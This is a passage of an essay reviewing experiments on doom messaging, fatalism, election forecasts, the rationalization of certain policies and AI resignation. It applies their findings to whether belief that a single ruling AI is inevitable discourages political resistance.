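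Policy support hardly changed on average, but it fell among participants who believed less strongly in climate change. They were a minority, since belief averaged about 86 on the 100-point scale. A gloomy message may therefore do the most harm among the people campaigners still need to persuade.

### Passing on a tip and searching for numbers

The four outcomes differ in how much effort and commitment they require. Rating a carbon tax takes a few seconds. Agreeing to post something on social media takes a little more commitment, since friends will see it. The tree-planting task requires several minutes of dull searching through pages of sixty numbers. Doom messages increased sharing but reduced tree planting, so whether researchers recommended them would have depended on which outcome they measured. The tree-planting result bears most directly on demobilization because the task measures willingness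 to make an effort.

This result is hard to explain by despair alone, though writers have often told it that way. The researchers asked participants about a post with a practical tip, that giving up meat and dairy for two of the day's three meals could cut emissions from food by 60 per cent. People who thought nothing could be done would have little reason to pass that on. Nobody in the tournament posted a catastrophic meme, and the researchers didn't measure voting. Yet Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), a commentary co-written by one of the researchers, claims that the tournament found more or less the behaviour of an imagined person who thinks we are all doomed, stays on the couch on election day and posts catastrophic memes.

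The length of the exercise, rather than despair, could also explain the tree-planting result. Three other messages lowered the number of pages completed. One invited people to work together, one brought the effects of climate change closer to home, and one asked people to write to a child of today about what they had done to protect the planet. It is hard to see the letter as a message of doom. These three messages and the doom message took the longest to complete, whereas the control group had to spend only ten seconds on a passage from Dickens. Someone who has set aside fifteen minutes for a survey will have less patience for number puzzles after a long exercise than after a short one.

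After Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, some of the negative effects remained, but five shorter messages appeared to increase tree planting. The doom message was not one of them. The researchers suggest that the negative effects may have come from learned helplessness, the sense that one's efforts are futile, or from a shortage of time. Half the participants completed all eight pages, so their scores could not show whether a message had made them more motivated.

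A follow-up by Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, removed the problem of time by making both options in each choice last ten seconds. People in six countries received the same messages, then repeatedly chose between resting, which earned a small donation for a charity, and trying to earn a larger donation by clicking a set number of boxes. The number ranged from 50 to 95 per cent of the most that each person had managed in a trial run. Half the choices benefited a climate charity and half a charity that feeds the hungry, so the researchers could tell whether a message increased motivation to help the climate in particular or motivation in general.

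Two messages consistently increased effort for the climate. One described climate action as a patriotic way to protect the national way of life. The other, about effects close to home, had reduced tree planting in the tournament. That it raised effort once everyone's time was equal suggests that a shortage of time explains at least part of the tournament's losses. The doom message was not one of the two, so its effect on effort remains unclear. The sample also has a weakness, because only 3,055 of the 5,866 eligible people who reached the task remained in the analysis. Most of the others had missed more than a fifth of the choices, and people discouraged by a message might well be overrepresented among them.

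Neither task resembles political work. People plant a tree or click for a charity alone, and a reader of the doom message might decide that one tree is useless while still thinking that a law would help. The tournament's researchers recommend that later studies look at activism, advocacy and civic participation. In a linked experiment, academics predicted the messages' effects on belief and policy support better than members of the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about confident accounts of how doom messages affect people, including Mann's.

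### Gloomy words about an American law

An American experiment published in 2024 tested descriptions of the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that included $369 billion to fight climate change. The 1,760 participants were a nationally representative sample. All the descriptions covered the law's rebates, tax credits and expected effect on emissions. Some participants read a version that credited President Biden and leading Democrats. Some read a fatalistic preamble warning that climate change "may soon outpace our ability to adapt" and that a mass extinction was under way.

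Republicans and Independents supported the law less when they read that Democrats were behind it. The fatalistic preamble reduced support among Independents, but the researchers reported no such drop among Democrats or Republicans. They concluded that the law might be vulnerable to repeal, partly because of how people talk about it.

The result for Independents is the best direct evidence that fatalistic language can reduce support for a policy. But it comes from only one of three subgroups, so it may be due to chance. It also has at least two possible explanations. Independents may have decided that no law could help, or they may have thought this law was too small a response to a mass extinction. The second explanation does not involve giving up, since someone who wants a much stronger law will also rate this one lower.

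### Whether doom sounds manipulative

Readers may also turn against a gloomy message because they feel emotionally manipulated. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden studied this in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (2026), with 521 people in the United Kingdom. Half watched a short video that warned them about emotional manipulation in headlines and gave mild examples, such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". Psychologists call this inoculation. The other half watched a video about drawing. Everyone then scrolled through an imitation social media feed and rated how manipulative eight climate headlines were on a scale from 1 to 7. Four of the headlines were written in a doom style.

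Even without the warning, people found the doom headlines more manipulative than ordinary ones (4.40 versus 3.31). Each extra point of perceived manipulation was associated with intentions to act for the environment that were about 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. O'Boyle and colleagues concluded that climate communicators should reconsider using doom to mobilise people.

The study's own data give a reason to doubt that step. Every participant saw the doom headlines, so the experiment couldn't test how the headlines affect intentions. It could test the effect of finding them more manipulative, because the warning video raised the average manipulativeness rating from 4.40 to 5.34. If perceived manipulation weakened intentions at the rate just given, that rise should have lowered them by about 0.12. Instead, intentions were 3.32 in the group that saw the video and 3.28 among the others,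 which is no real difference. The original link probably reflects who finds such headlines manipulative. Right-leaning participants found them more manipulative than left-leaning ones did, and they were also more suspicious of ordinary climate headlines.

### Hope and examples of success

If hopelessness were holding people back, messages that restore hope should increase effort. The tournament included such a message, about collective efficacy. One group read that there was still time to limit climate change, that earlier generations had repaired the ozone layer, and that local protests had helped push the governors of five Midwestern states to build a charging network for electric cars.

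The message raised belief in climate change even among sceptics, and raised support for climate policy among people whose initial belief was moderate to high. But it did not increase tree planting, and neither did any other message before the adjustment for time. The appeal to work together reduced sharing by up to 12 per cent among the strongest sceptics, who may not have felt that they belonged to the group.

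Other experiments on positive or personal messages have also found that feelings change more easily than actions. In one, 1,654 American parents read either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, which appeared to come from either a generic person or the reader's own child. Both kinds of letter increased parents' concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity. The letters from the reader's child worked no better than the generic ones.

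Mann has since helped research this question himself in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people. According to Anthropocene's *Many people believe climate change is happening, but most don't act. Why?* (2025), the most effective was getting people to think about the future, especially their own and that of people they care about. Telling people the size of their own carbon footprint, a popular approach, failed to change their behaviour.

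Experiments have found mixed effects for both frightening and hopeful messages. *Interindividual differences in environmentally relevant positive trait affect impacts sustainable behavior* summarises earlier experiments in which frightening messages variously increased people's willingness to act, had no effect, or made them less confident that action would work. Hopeful messages also worked in some cases, failed in others, and sometimes caused resentment. Some studies therefore support the claim that doom paralyses people and hope motivates them, while others support the reverse.

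### "This is terrible" and "this cannot be changed"

Part of this disagreement may come from the messages. What people call doom usually combines a claim about severity, that the harm will be enormous, with a claim about unavoidability, that nothing anyone does will prevent it. These claims are logically separate. A house fire, for example, is severe but often avoidable.

Members of the public also distinguish severity from inevitability. *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues, 2026) cites survey results in which about 60 per cent of people in high-income countries think it likely that climate change will cause human extinction if nothing is done to limit it. That is an extreme view of severity, but "if nothing is done" leaves the outcome open. Only a quarter of people in the Ipsos surveys thought climate change was already beyond control. The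 two surveys covered different countries, so the comparison is rough, but evidently many people expect something terrible without regarding it as settled.

Most of the experiments varied the first claim and left the second vague or implied its opposite:

| Experiment | What readers of the gloomy text learned | Did it claim that nothing could be done? |
|---|---|---|
| Vlasceanu and colleagues, 63 countries | Change is faster, and its possible consequences worse, than people think | No |
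| Inflation Reduction Act, United States | A mass extinction is under way and adaptation may soon fail | Partly, but a law expected to cut emissions came next |
| O'Boyle and colleagues, United Kingdom | Everyone saw the same doom-style headlines | Not tested, since nobody was assigned to avoid them |

Two experiments in Spain, reported in *The limits of alarm* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2025), come close to testing the effect of severity alone. The first showed everyone a graph of projected temperatures up to 2100 and varied how steeply the line rose. The second held the temperature constant and varied which natural disasters would become likely. Neither change had a significant effect on support for publicly funded climate measures or on how much of their own money people would pay. Similarly, American viewers of *The Day After* came away with a more horrible picture of nuclear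 war but did not change their opinions on policy.

In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, some people read a doom-and-gloom text that stressed the harm of inaction, and others read neutral information. Those who read the gloomy text were no more likely to take part in a real task, categorising pictures, and across all the studies combined they were slightly less likely to. If this small difference is real, fatalism can't easily explain it, because a warning about the harm of inaction implies that action would help. Readers may instead have found the text unpleasant or pushy.

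When a message combines the claims that climate change will be severe and that it can't be stopped, testing that message alone can't separate their effects. Suppose that 40 in 100 people would donate to a campaign after reading something neutral, that learning how bad the harm would be adds 10 donors, and that learning it can't be prevented removes 10. A message containing both claims would leave 40 donors, and researchers would report that doom messages have no effect, although each claim had a large one. If the message left only 35 donors, they might advise campaigners to say less about the danger, even though only the claim that nothing could be done had reduced donations. The two claims may also affect each other. Fear seems to work best when people can do something effective about the threat, so a severe threat might increase effort among people who think it preventable and reduce it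 among people who don't.

Separating the effect of severity from the effect of inevitability takes four texts, which describe climate change as severe and preventable, severe and unpreventable, mild and preventable, or mild and unpreventable. A study of AI unification could use the same design, describing a single ruling AI as either cruel or tolerable and either avoidable or certain. The existing climate experiments are mainly evidence about the effect of saying that a ruling AI would be terrible, and much weaker evidence about the effect of saying that it is coming regardless, which is the belief at issue here.

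### A trial about collapse and a trial about human nature

Two newer experiments address the question more directly, though neither team appears to have published its main results. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, registered a trial with 10,000 Americans. One group would receive projections of climate damage from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Another would receive the same projections along with forecasts of economic and population growth. Each would have its own control group.

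The second kind of information is meant for people whom the team calls doomers. They expect climate damage to grow and the world's population or average income to fall a lot by 2100. In the IPCC's middle scenario, both population and average income rise. The information is therefore meant to weaken these people's belief in collapse, whereas the messages in other experiments are meant to frighten people.

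The researchers asked whether someone who thinks collapse is inevitable might give up on policy or support drastic measures. For AI unification, the equivalent responses would be withdrawal and stronger resistance. The researchers' registered predictions lean towards support for drastic measures. They expected the fuller information to increase support for moderate steps, such as labelling and modest carbon taxes, and to reduce support for more extreme ones, such as bans on fossil fuels. One outcome measure has participants choose between keeping a bonus and using it to reduce carbon emissions.

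The team surveyed more than 10,000 people in November and December 2025. In February 2026 it presented early patterns, which it called very preliminary, from about 6,000 of them. Even a clear result will need careful interpretation, because people can expect a poorer and emptier world without thinking that nobody can prevent it. News that the economy will probably grow makes the future look less severe as well as less hopeless.

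*Wired to fail*, an experiment planned for spring 2026, tests an argument much more like the evolutionary case for AI unification. Many writers say the response to climate change has been slow because evolution equipped people to deal with immediate, visible dangers but not distant, abstract ones. The researchers suspect that this explanation makes paralysis seem natural and unavoidable, and could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. They planned to randomly assign people to read a text making the evolutionary argument, a text about successful climate campaigns, or an unrelated text, and then measure fatalism, belief in collective efficacy, support for policies and intentions to act.

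*Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change*, a critical review, disputes this explanation on the grounds that it plays down the differences within and between populations and oversimplifies the psychological research. All human societies share the same evolved psychology, yet some have cut emissions much more than others, so their shared psychology can't determine the outcome. Assadi's competing firms and Rainey's merging organisms raise a similar question about whether a process that has long shaped life leaves any room for what people decide now.

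The experiment has two advantages over the doom studies. Its evolutionary text is about whether people can act, so it varies something close to unavoidability while keeping the severity of the damage mostly constant. It also includes an unrelated text, so researchers can tell whether the evolutionary story lowers people's sense of efficacy or the success story raises it.

The climate text is an imperfect match for messages about AI unification. It locates the obstacle in human minds, which a reader might try to compensate for, whereas an argument from competition among AI systems puts the cause outside the reader. The climate text also explains why people have been slow to act without claiming that they will fail. And the experiment measures intentions rather than behavior, so a reader who reports less hope about collective action might still take part in it.

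## Experiments on certainty in pandemics, elections and new laws

Outside climate research, several experiments have randomly varied how certain or unavoidable an outcome appeared to participants. The outcomes were catching a virus, losing a vote and having to obey a new law, all smaller and closer to everyday life than a single ruling AI. Even so, these experiments come closer than the climate ones to testing the effect of an inevitability belief by itself.

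### When infection seems likely anyway

In the last week of March 2020, just after Britain entered its first lockdown, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues surveyed 3,610 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Some participants read that a person with COVID-19 typically infects two others, some read that the number was five, and a control group read neither. Both figures came from real epidemiological studies, whose estimates at the time ranged from one to six. All participants then gave their own estimate and said how likely they were to wash their hands frequently, work from home and avoid meeting people at high risk, both over the next week and in two months if the outbreak was still going on.

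Most people thought the virus far more infectious than the experts did. The control group's average guess was 29, compared with 26 among people who read "five" and 21 among those who read "two", so even the higher figure was reassuring.

Because chance decided who read which number, the researchers could estimate the effect of the belief itself. The calculation runs as follows:

1. People who read "five" gave estimates about 5 higher, on average, than people who read "two".
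2. The share who said they would avoid meeting high-risk people over the two months was about 2.5 percentage points lower among those who read "five".
3. If the message affected behaviour only by changing the estimate, each extra person in the estimate cost 2.5 ÷ 5, or about 0.5 percentage points.

Economists call the randomly assigned message an instrument for the belief. The estimate would be wrong if the message also affected people's answers other than through the belief, for instance by making them think about infection just before they answered. The researchers therefore left the control group out of this calculation and compared the two groups that had just read about infectiousness, whose messages differed only in the number.

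Akesson and colleagues named the result the fatalism effect. Willingness to wash hands over two months also fell, by about 0.26 points for each extra person. The fall in willingness to work from home could have been due to chance, and many participants had jobs they couldn't do from home.

The evidence supports the direction of the effect better than its size. The researchers suggest that correcting people's exaggerated estimates could bring substantial gains. The group that read "two" still guessed 21 on average. At half a percentage point for each person taken off the estimate, lowering it to 5 should make another 8 per cent of them willing to avoid high-risk people, but only about 6 per cent were not already willing. So the effect must shrink at some point. The researchers also did not check what participants did afterwards.

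### Why precaution can lose its value

Akesson and colleagues offer a model in which giving up is a reasonable response. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to see her friends. If she avoids them, she might still catch the virus while shopping, with probability *p*. If she sees them, she might also catch it from them, with probability *q*. If the two risks are independent, avoiding her friends protects her only in the cases where she would have escaped infection at the shops and then caught it from a friend, so it lowers her risk by *q* × (1 − *p*).

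| How infectious she thinks the virus is | Risk if she stays in (*p*) | Risk from her friends (*q*) | Total risk if she goes out | Risk she avoids by staying in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately | 20% | 40% | 52% | 32 points |
| Highly | 40% | 60% | 76% | 36 points |
| Extremely | 70% | 90% | 97% | 27 points |

If seeing her friends is worth a 30-point risk to her, she stays in when she thinks the virus is moderately or highly infectious but goes out when she thinks it is extremely infectious. More alarm makes her more careful up to a point, then less careful because she expects to catch the virus at the shops whatever she does.

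If both risks rise by equal amounts, the turning point comes when *p* and *q* add up to 1. Her total risk from going out is then at least 75 per cent, so on these assumptions only someone who already thinks infection very likely can become fatalistic in this way. The threshold is lower if news about the virus raises the unavoidable risk faster than the avoidable one.

The same formula can be applied to the argument that stopping one AI developer is useless because another will take its place. Suppose a law would stop a company that has a 40 per cent chance of building a system that ends up in control. If the remaining companies have a combined 10 per cent chance, the law cuts the overall risk by 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 points. If they have a 90 per cent chance, it cuts the risk by 4 points. The risk from other companies would not reduce the value of a treaty that covered every developer, so a belief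 in unification could discourage work on national rules without weakening the case for an international agreement.

There are other explanations for what the participants said. The researchers acknowledge that people may have cared more about the epidemic than about their own risk, and may have concluded that one careful person would make no difference when so many would be infected. Participants also became less optimistic about the future, by about 1 percentage point for each extra person in their estimate. The researchers take this as a sign that people understood the message, but pessimistic people may also be less inclined to make an effort, without having calculated anything.

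### Elections that look settled

Voters face a similar problem to people in a pandemic, because a vote matters only if the result is still open. Political scientists often write that a person will vote if *P* × *B* + *D* > *C*, where *P* is the chance that their vote decides the result, *B* is the benefit if their side wins, *D* is their sense of duty, and *C* is the trouble of voting. A forecast that convinces them the result is settled pushes their estimate of *P* towards zero.

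In the first part of *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) asked 4,151 Americans to read about an invented Senate race. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, and others saw the candidate's chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 55 per cent of the vote had an 87 per cent chance of winning. People who saw "55 per cent" guessed that the candidate would get 56.5 per cent of the vote. Those who saw "87 per cent" guessed 64.6 per cent, which would be a landslide, and felt more certain who would win.

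Then 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. Voting cost $1. A player gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's supposed share of the vote and its chance of winning. The researchers had picked both numbers at random.

Fewer people paid to vote as the chance of winning moved further from 50 per cent. A 70 per cent chance lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points compared with even odds, and a 90 per cent chance lowered it by 6.9. The expected vote share had no detectable effect. Westwood and colleagues found no sign that likely winners behaved differently from likely losers, so feeling sure of victory seems to have discouraged voting about as much as feeling sure of defeat.

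A vote cost $1 and winning paid $4 more than losing, so a player who cared only about money should have voted only if the chance of casting the deciding vote exceeded a quarter. Hardly anyone in a large group could have such a chance. Yet in follow-up games, with groups of 4 to about 500 people, group size made no difference. Players seem to have acted on a rough sense of whether the contest was still open. If people treat political campaigns similarly, hearing that their contribution is a tiny part of the total may discourage them less than hearing that the matter is settled.

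Others disputed how much of this carries over to real elections. The forecaster Nate Silver said that the participants were underconfident, and people who saw an 87 per cent chance did put the candidate's likelihood of winning at only about 70 per cent. But people who saw the equivalent vote share put it at 60 per cent, so the forecast did make the race look more settled. Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar studies with Lucy Shen, found that the format had no significant effect on whether people said they intended to vote, even after pooling four studies with 854 participants. Westwood's team replied that it is easy to say you will vote. In their own survey 93 per cent of people said they would, which left almost no room for a difference, and the effect appeared once voting cost something. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), reviewing the dispute in *so what about that claim that probabilistic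 election forecasts depress voter turnout*, thought the null result was too noisy to be informative and said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

Evidence from real elections is mixed too. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters different polls before the 2010 American governors' elections, some suggesting a close race and some not. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between closeness and turnout. But Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, reported that these messages worked. They argue that earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a different kind of appeal, so the difference in wording could hide or imitate the effect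 of a difference in belief.

The largest effect that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories, which used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had come out. Turnout was 12 percentage points lower under that arrangement. Those voters nearly knew the result, while the American voters in 2010 had only a poll to add to what they already knew, and a sense of duty that no poll could remove. Together these results suggest that a forecast has to be nearly conclusive before it keeps many people from something they are used to doing. Joining a campaign about AI is not a habit for most people and takes much more time than voting, so a weaker forecast might be enough to put them off.

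### Laws that will pass and laws that might not

An election game measures effort, but people's opinions of an outcome may also change once they think it is certain. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) addressed a contradiction in earlier research. In some studies, people who lost a freedom talked themselves into accepting the loss, which psychologists call rationalization. In others, they resented the loss and valued the freedom more, which is called reactance. Laurin and colleagues suspected that the response depended on whether the restriction was certain.

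In one experiment, 76 students read that experts considered lower speed limits in cities safer, and then said what they thought of the limits. Some also read that the government had decided to introduce them and that the law would definitely take effect. Others read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who had read only the experts' opinion, those told the law was certain liked it more, and those told it was only probable liked it less. These differences came from students who drove often, while those who rarely drove hardly reacted either way.

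In a second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. Those who read that the American ban was certain to pass rated using a phone while driving as less important to them than did those who read that the Indian ban was certain to pass. When the American ban still had a chance of failing, people rated it as more important, whether that chance was reasonable or quite small. The Indian ban produced neither response, so people were not just taking the government's confidence as a sign that the law was good.

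These studies are small, with about 25 students per group in the first and 32 people per group in the second, and several of the differences are barely statistically significant. They also measured only opinions, so nobody knows whether the people who resented a probable speed limit would have gone to a meeting to oppose it. The researchers doubted that people would rationalize every restriction that was certain to take effect. They thought that something sudden or abhorrent, such as a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages, might provoke resistance however final it was.

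Laurin later looked for the same change around real events. Her *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, reports three field studies. San Franciscans surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more favourable to it than those surveyed just before. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers remembered having smoked less in those places than they had reported earlier. Americans rated Donald Trump's presidency more positively in the three days after his 2017 inauguration than they had beforehand. This included people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

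The inauguration had been practically certain for weeks, so certainty can't fully explain the change. Laurin thinks an outcome feels real only when it has begun. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025), in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, found a similar pattern for smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits in surveys with nearly 50,000 answers. They attribute the early opposition to people focusing on what they personally stand to lose, which they do less once the policy is in place.

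Not every change wins people over this way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, while its decision on same-sex marriage moved opinion less. People who object to a mandate may also resist other measures that they are still free to refuse. *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021), based on German and American studies during the pandemic, found that anger at compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could make people less willing to have a flu jab or follow other protective measures.

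In the model of prevention and shaping, someone certain that a singleton is coming should work on making it accountable. Rationalization would damage that work, because a person who has persuaded himself that the singleton won't be so bad sees less need for courts that could overrule it or a way to dismiss its managers. A survey that asked about despair would miss him because he hasn't lost hope.

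### A forecast that moved people to the right

The Census Bureau had projected that racial and ethnic minorities would together outnumber non-Hispanic whites by about 2042, a forecast that many white Americans disliked. In 2014 the psychologists Maureen Craig and Jennifer Richeson published four experiments on how white Americans responded to it, *On the Precipice of a "Majority-Minority" America*. White Americans who belonged to neither main party leaned further towards the Republicans after learning that minorities already outnumbered whites in California. White participants of all parties who read about the national projection took more conservative positions than those who read something else, even on subjects with no obvious connection to race, such as defence spending.

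None of the participants in these experiments read that the change could be prevented, but the forecast still moved them to the right. If expecting an unwelcome change simply made people passive, their politics should have stayed the same or drifted towards indifference. Craig and Richeson attribute the shift to a perceived threat to white Americans' status. In one experiment, the forecast no longer moved participants to the right when they also read that white Americans would probably keep higher average incomes and more wealth than other groups.

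That detail changes what the forecast was about. The population figures looked settled, but the threatened readers minded losing their position. That loss was still uncertain, and voting conservative might prevent it. Their response is therefore compatible with that of Laurin's students, who resisted a speed limit while it could still fail, and it also fits the race response.

Later researchers narrowed the finding. Dowell Myers and Morris Levy (2018) gave white Americans different news stories based on the same projections. A story about whites becoming a minority aroused more anger and anxiety than one about a country growing more diverse through mixed marriages, whose children often also think of themselves as white. *Political Ideology Moderates White Americans' Reactions to Racial Demographic Change* (2022), which Richeson co-wrote, found that reactions varied with political ideology.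 So the average shift to the right hides differences between liberals and conservatives, and part of it depends on how the story is told. All of these studies measured opinions soon after people had read a short text. They also compared people who had read the forecast with people who hadn't, so they don't show whether a certain forecast has a stronger effect than a likely one.

Removing a threat may make people less likely to act. In a field experiment with 14,000 registered American voters before a midterm election, Cao and Athey (2024) tested an intervention meant to reduce partisan hostility and increase trust in elections. Trust rose by 5 percentage points, but turnout fell by 1.4 points, mostly among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that moderates felt less need to vote. The lower turnout resembles the apathy that came from reassurance after the nuclear test ban treaty.

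### When certainty weakens effort and when it strengthens it

These experiments disagree less than they seem to, because people in them were certain of different things and had different ways to respond. Three conditions account for most of the pattern, although no single experiment has varied all of them:

1. How much chance people think remains. In the voting game, effort fell steadily as the odds moved away from even. In Laurin's experiments, resentment of a restriction survived until the last bit of doubt had gone, and then turned into acceptance.
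2. Whether the forecast threatens a group that people identify with, while leaving the group's fate open. The readers of the census projection met both parts of this condition, and reassuring them about their status was enough to remove the effect.
3. Whether the available act would prevent the outcome or help people to live with it. Only prevention loses its point when the outcome is certain.

The evidence for the last condition is indirect, because Akesson and colleagues asked only about precautions against spreading or catching the virus. Someone who had given up on avoiding infection might still have prepared for it by stocking the kitchen and arranging for a neighbour to look after the children, as survivalists in the 1980s prepared their households for nuclear war.

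The first condition gives two different predictions for the same person when applied to AI. Few people who hear that a single AI is bound to rule will be completely sure of it, because experts publicly disagree. Based on Laurin's results, such a person should still resent the prospect, but the voting game results imply that they should already be less willing to spend time or money opposing it. Opinion polls might then show widespread hostility to concentrated AI power while campaigners find few volunteers, and the forecast would have contributed to both.

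Claims that AI unification is certain would also be harder to judge than election forecasts. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes a paper in which Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to check empirically how good the forecasters are. There have been dozens of presidential elections, but unification would happen once at most. Listeners have no record to help them tell a well-founded "inevitable" from a confident guess, so they may rely on how sure the speaker sounds.

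The comparison with new laws is weakest on timing. A smoking ban begins on a known day, and Laurin found that people changed their minds within that week. Unification would probably have no clear start date. If it came through a long series of mergers, government contracts and dependencies, people might get used to each one as it took effect and never consider the whole as a single proposal. That would make acceptance more likely, even among people who had never believed that unification was inevitable. A sudden takeover by one developer would be closer to Laurin's example of state-arranged marriages, and could provoke resistance when it was too late to do much.

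Whether the threat mobilises anyone depends on which group people think is losing. A forecast that all of humanity will lose control together gives people no rival party to vote against and no side to join. A forecast that a foreign power will own the AI that rules us is much closer to the census story, because it describes a threat to a particular group's standing and leaves the winner undecided. If the comparison holds, this forecast should motivate more effort than the general one, but much of that effort would go into winning the AI race.

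## Surveys, interviews and experiments on AI resignation

Studies of viruses, elections and speed limits offer indirect evidence about how people respond to AI. Researchers have also studied these responses directly, using workshops, online posts, polls and experiments. People in these studies were reacting to AI at school, in hospitals and at work, or to predictions about their own choices, not to the prospect of a single ruling AI. The findings therefore bear more on belief in AI's arrival or its harms than on belief in unification.

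### German students and the four pulls

In 2024 and 2025, researchers from Osnabrück University ran workshops for German high school students aged 15 to 18 on social media, data protection, systems that predict behaviour, and the stories people tell about AI. The students repeatedly said they had little influence over these things and little hope for the future. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026) drew on these conversations in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* to develop the concept of AI resignation, a feeling of powerlessness over AI's course. The concept concerns AI's arrival in phones, homework and jobs.

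The idea grew out of research on privacy. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow had used the term "digital resignation" for people who want to control their personal data but believe they can't. They saw this as a reasonable response to the power of the companies collecting the data, not as ignorance. Siebold and colleagues extend the idea from personal data to the future in general. They think four contradictory pulls produce the feeling:

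1. Students enjoy the apps and AI tools they use all day, but resent depending on them. Giving them up could mean losing touch with friends. One boy noticed that he was never bored any more, because he always reached for TikTok.
2. ChatGPT makes schoolwork easy, but students doubt that they are learning. "I think we're all just getting dumber," one said. Those who don't use it fear falling behind.
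3. Students set limits on their screen time, then switch the limits off. They usually blame their own weak will and not the design of the apps.
4. Students hope for good careers but feel that AI has already closed them off. One had always wanted to be an architect, and now expected AI to do that work soon.

The third pull explains most about how resignation might spread to politics. A girl who has failed ten times to stay off an app has evidence that her own efforts don't work, but she has no evidence about whether a law on app design would work, because she has never lived under one. If she concludes that nothing can be done, she has extended a conclusion about her own efforts to collective action.

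Siebold and colleagues argue that resignation demobilizes people by weakening their resistance in everyday use, their demand for stricter regulation, and their ability to imagine alternatives. They also describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which people who keep using systems they distrust make those systems harder for everyone to avoid, and companies can then present AI's spread as unstoppable. As an example, they cite the journalist Karen Hao's account of OpenAI executives telling critics that slowing down would only let competitors overtake the company.

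This argument is plausible, but the article is theoretical and doesn't report how many students took part, how many felt resigned, or whether those who did were less active than the others. The workshops may also have encouraged resignation by spending hours on predictive systems and the power of AI companies. The student who gave up on a career in architecture might still vote for a party that promised to regulate AI. Siebold and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which young Germans are more politically engaged than earlier generations despite seeing few ways of shaping the future, so feeling powerless about AI evidently doesn't stop a generation from taking part in politics.

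### Resigned posts about AI in medicine

Unlike students answering researchers' questions in a workshop, people writing on a public forum choose their own subjects. For *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 5.8 million posts and comments made between January 2020 and March 2026 in 14 medical communities on Reddit. They searched this collection for terms related to AI, labelled 1,400 threads by hand, and used the labelled threads to train a program that identified 6,514 discussions of security, privacy or trust.

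The writers showed four attitudes toward AI in medicine. Exploratory writers asked questions, such as who would be liable for an AI's mistake. Cautious writers accepted AI if doctors kept control and the law protected patients. Sceptical writers doubted that any safeguard would be enough. Resigned writers thought the course of AI was largely beyond their control, and they wrote more about adapting to it than about reducing its risks.

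The resigned category contains three opinions. Some writers called AI adoption inevitable and advised others to adapt. Some thought that drug companies, governments and financiers would decide the matter whatever anyone else wanted. Others thought that AI at the time was too limited to cause much harm, and one wrote that the problem was "YEARS away". Nayan and colleagues report a lower sense of urgency only for this last group. Its members resemble the Americans who stopped worrying about nuclear war after the test ban treaty, and they aren't fatalists. By contrast, a nurse who is sure that every hospital will adopt AI could think safeguards more urgent because every patient will need them.

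Nayan and colleagues don't report how many writers were resigned. The most common worries they counted were human oversight, in about 32 per cent of the discussions, and clinical safety, in about 30 per cent, so many of the writers were still arguing about how to supervise AI. But the sample contains only people who cared enough to write. It would miss a nurse who decided that nothing could be done and stopped reading about AI. No one can check whether a pseudonymous writer is a nurse, a patient or a salesman, either. The discussions are good evidence of how people express resignation, but not of how common it is or how it affects them.

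### Predictions about a person's own choice

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested something narrower, which is whether people change their behaviour when they think an AI has already predicted it. They adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that philosophers use to study rational choice, and ran four experiments with 1,305 people. The main game worked like this:

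1. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds either $3 or nothing.
2. An AI has supposedly predicted whether the player will take both boxes or only Box B.
3. If it predicted "only Box B", the box holds $3. If it predicted "both", the box is empty.
4. The player, who doesn't know the prediction, chooses. Nothing the player does now can change what is in Box B.

A player who takes both boxes gets one dollar more than a player who takes only Box B, whatever Box B holds. Yet in the first two experiments, 41 to 45 per cent of the people who thought an AI had made a prediction gave up the dollar, compared with 15 to 26 per cent when a random device had supposedly filled the box. Pooling the results, Naito and Shirado estimate that the AI's supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. No AI had predicted anything, and nobody had told the players that the AI was accurate.

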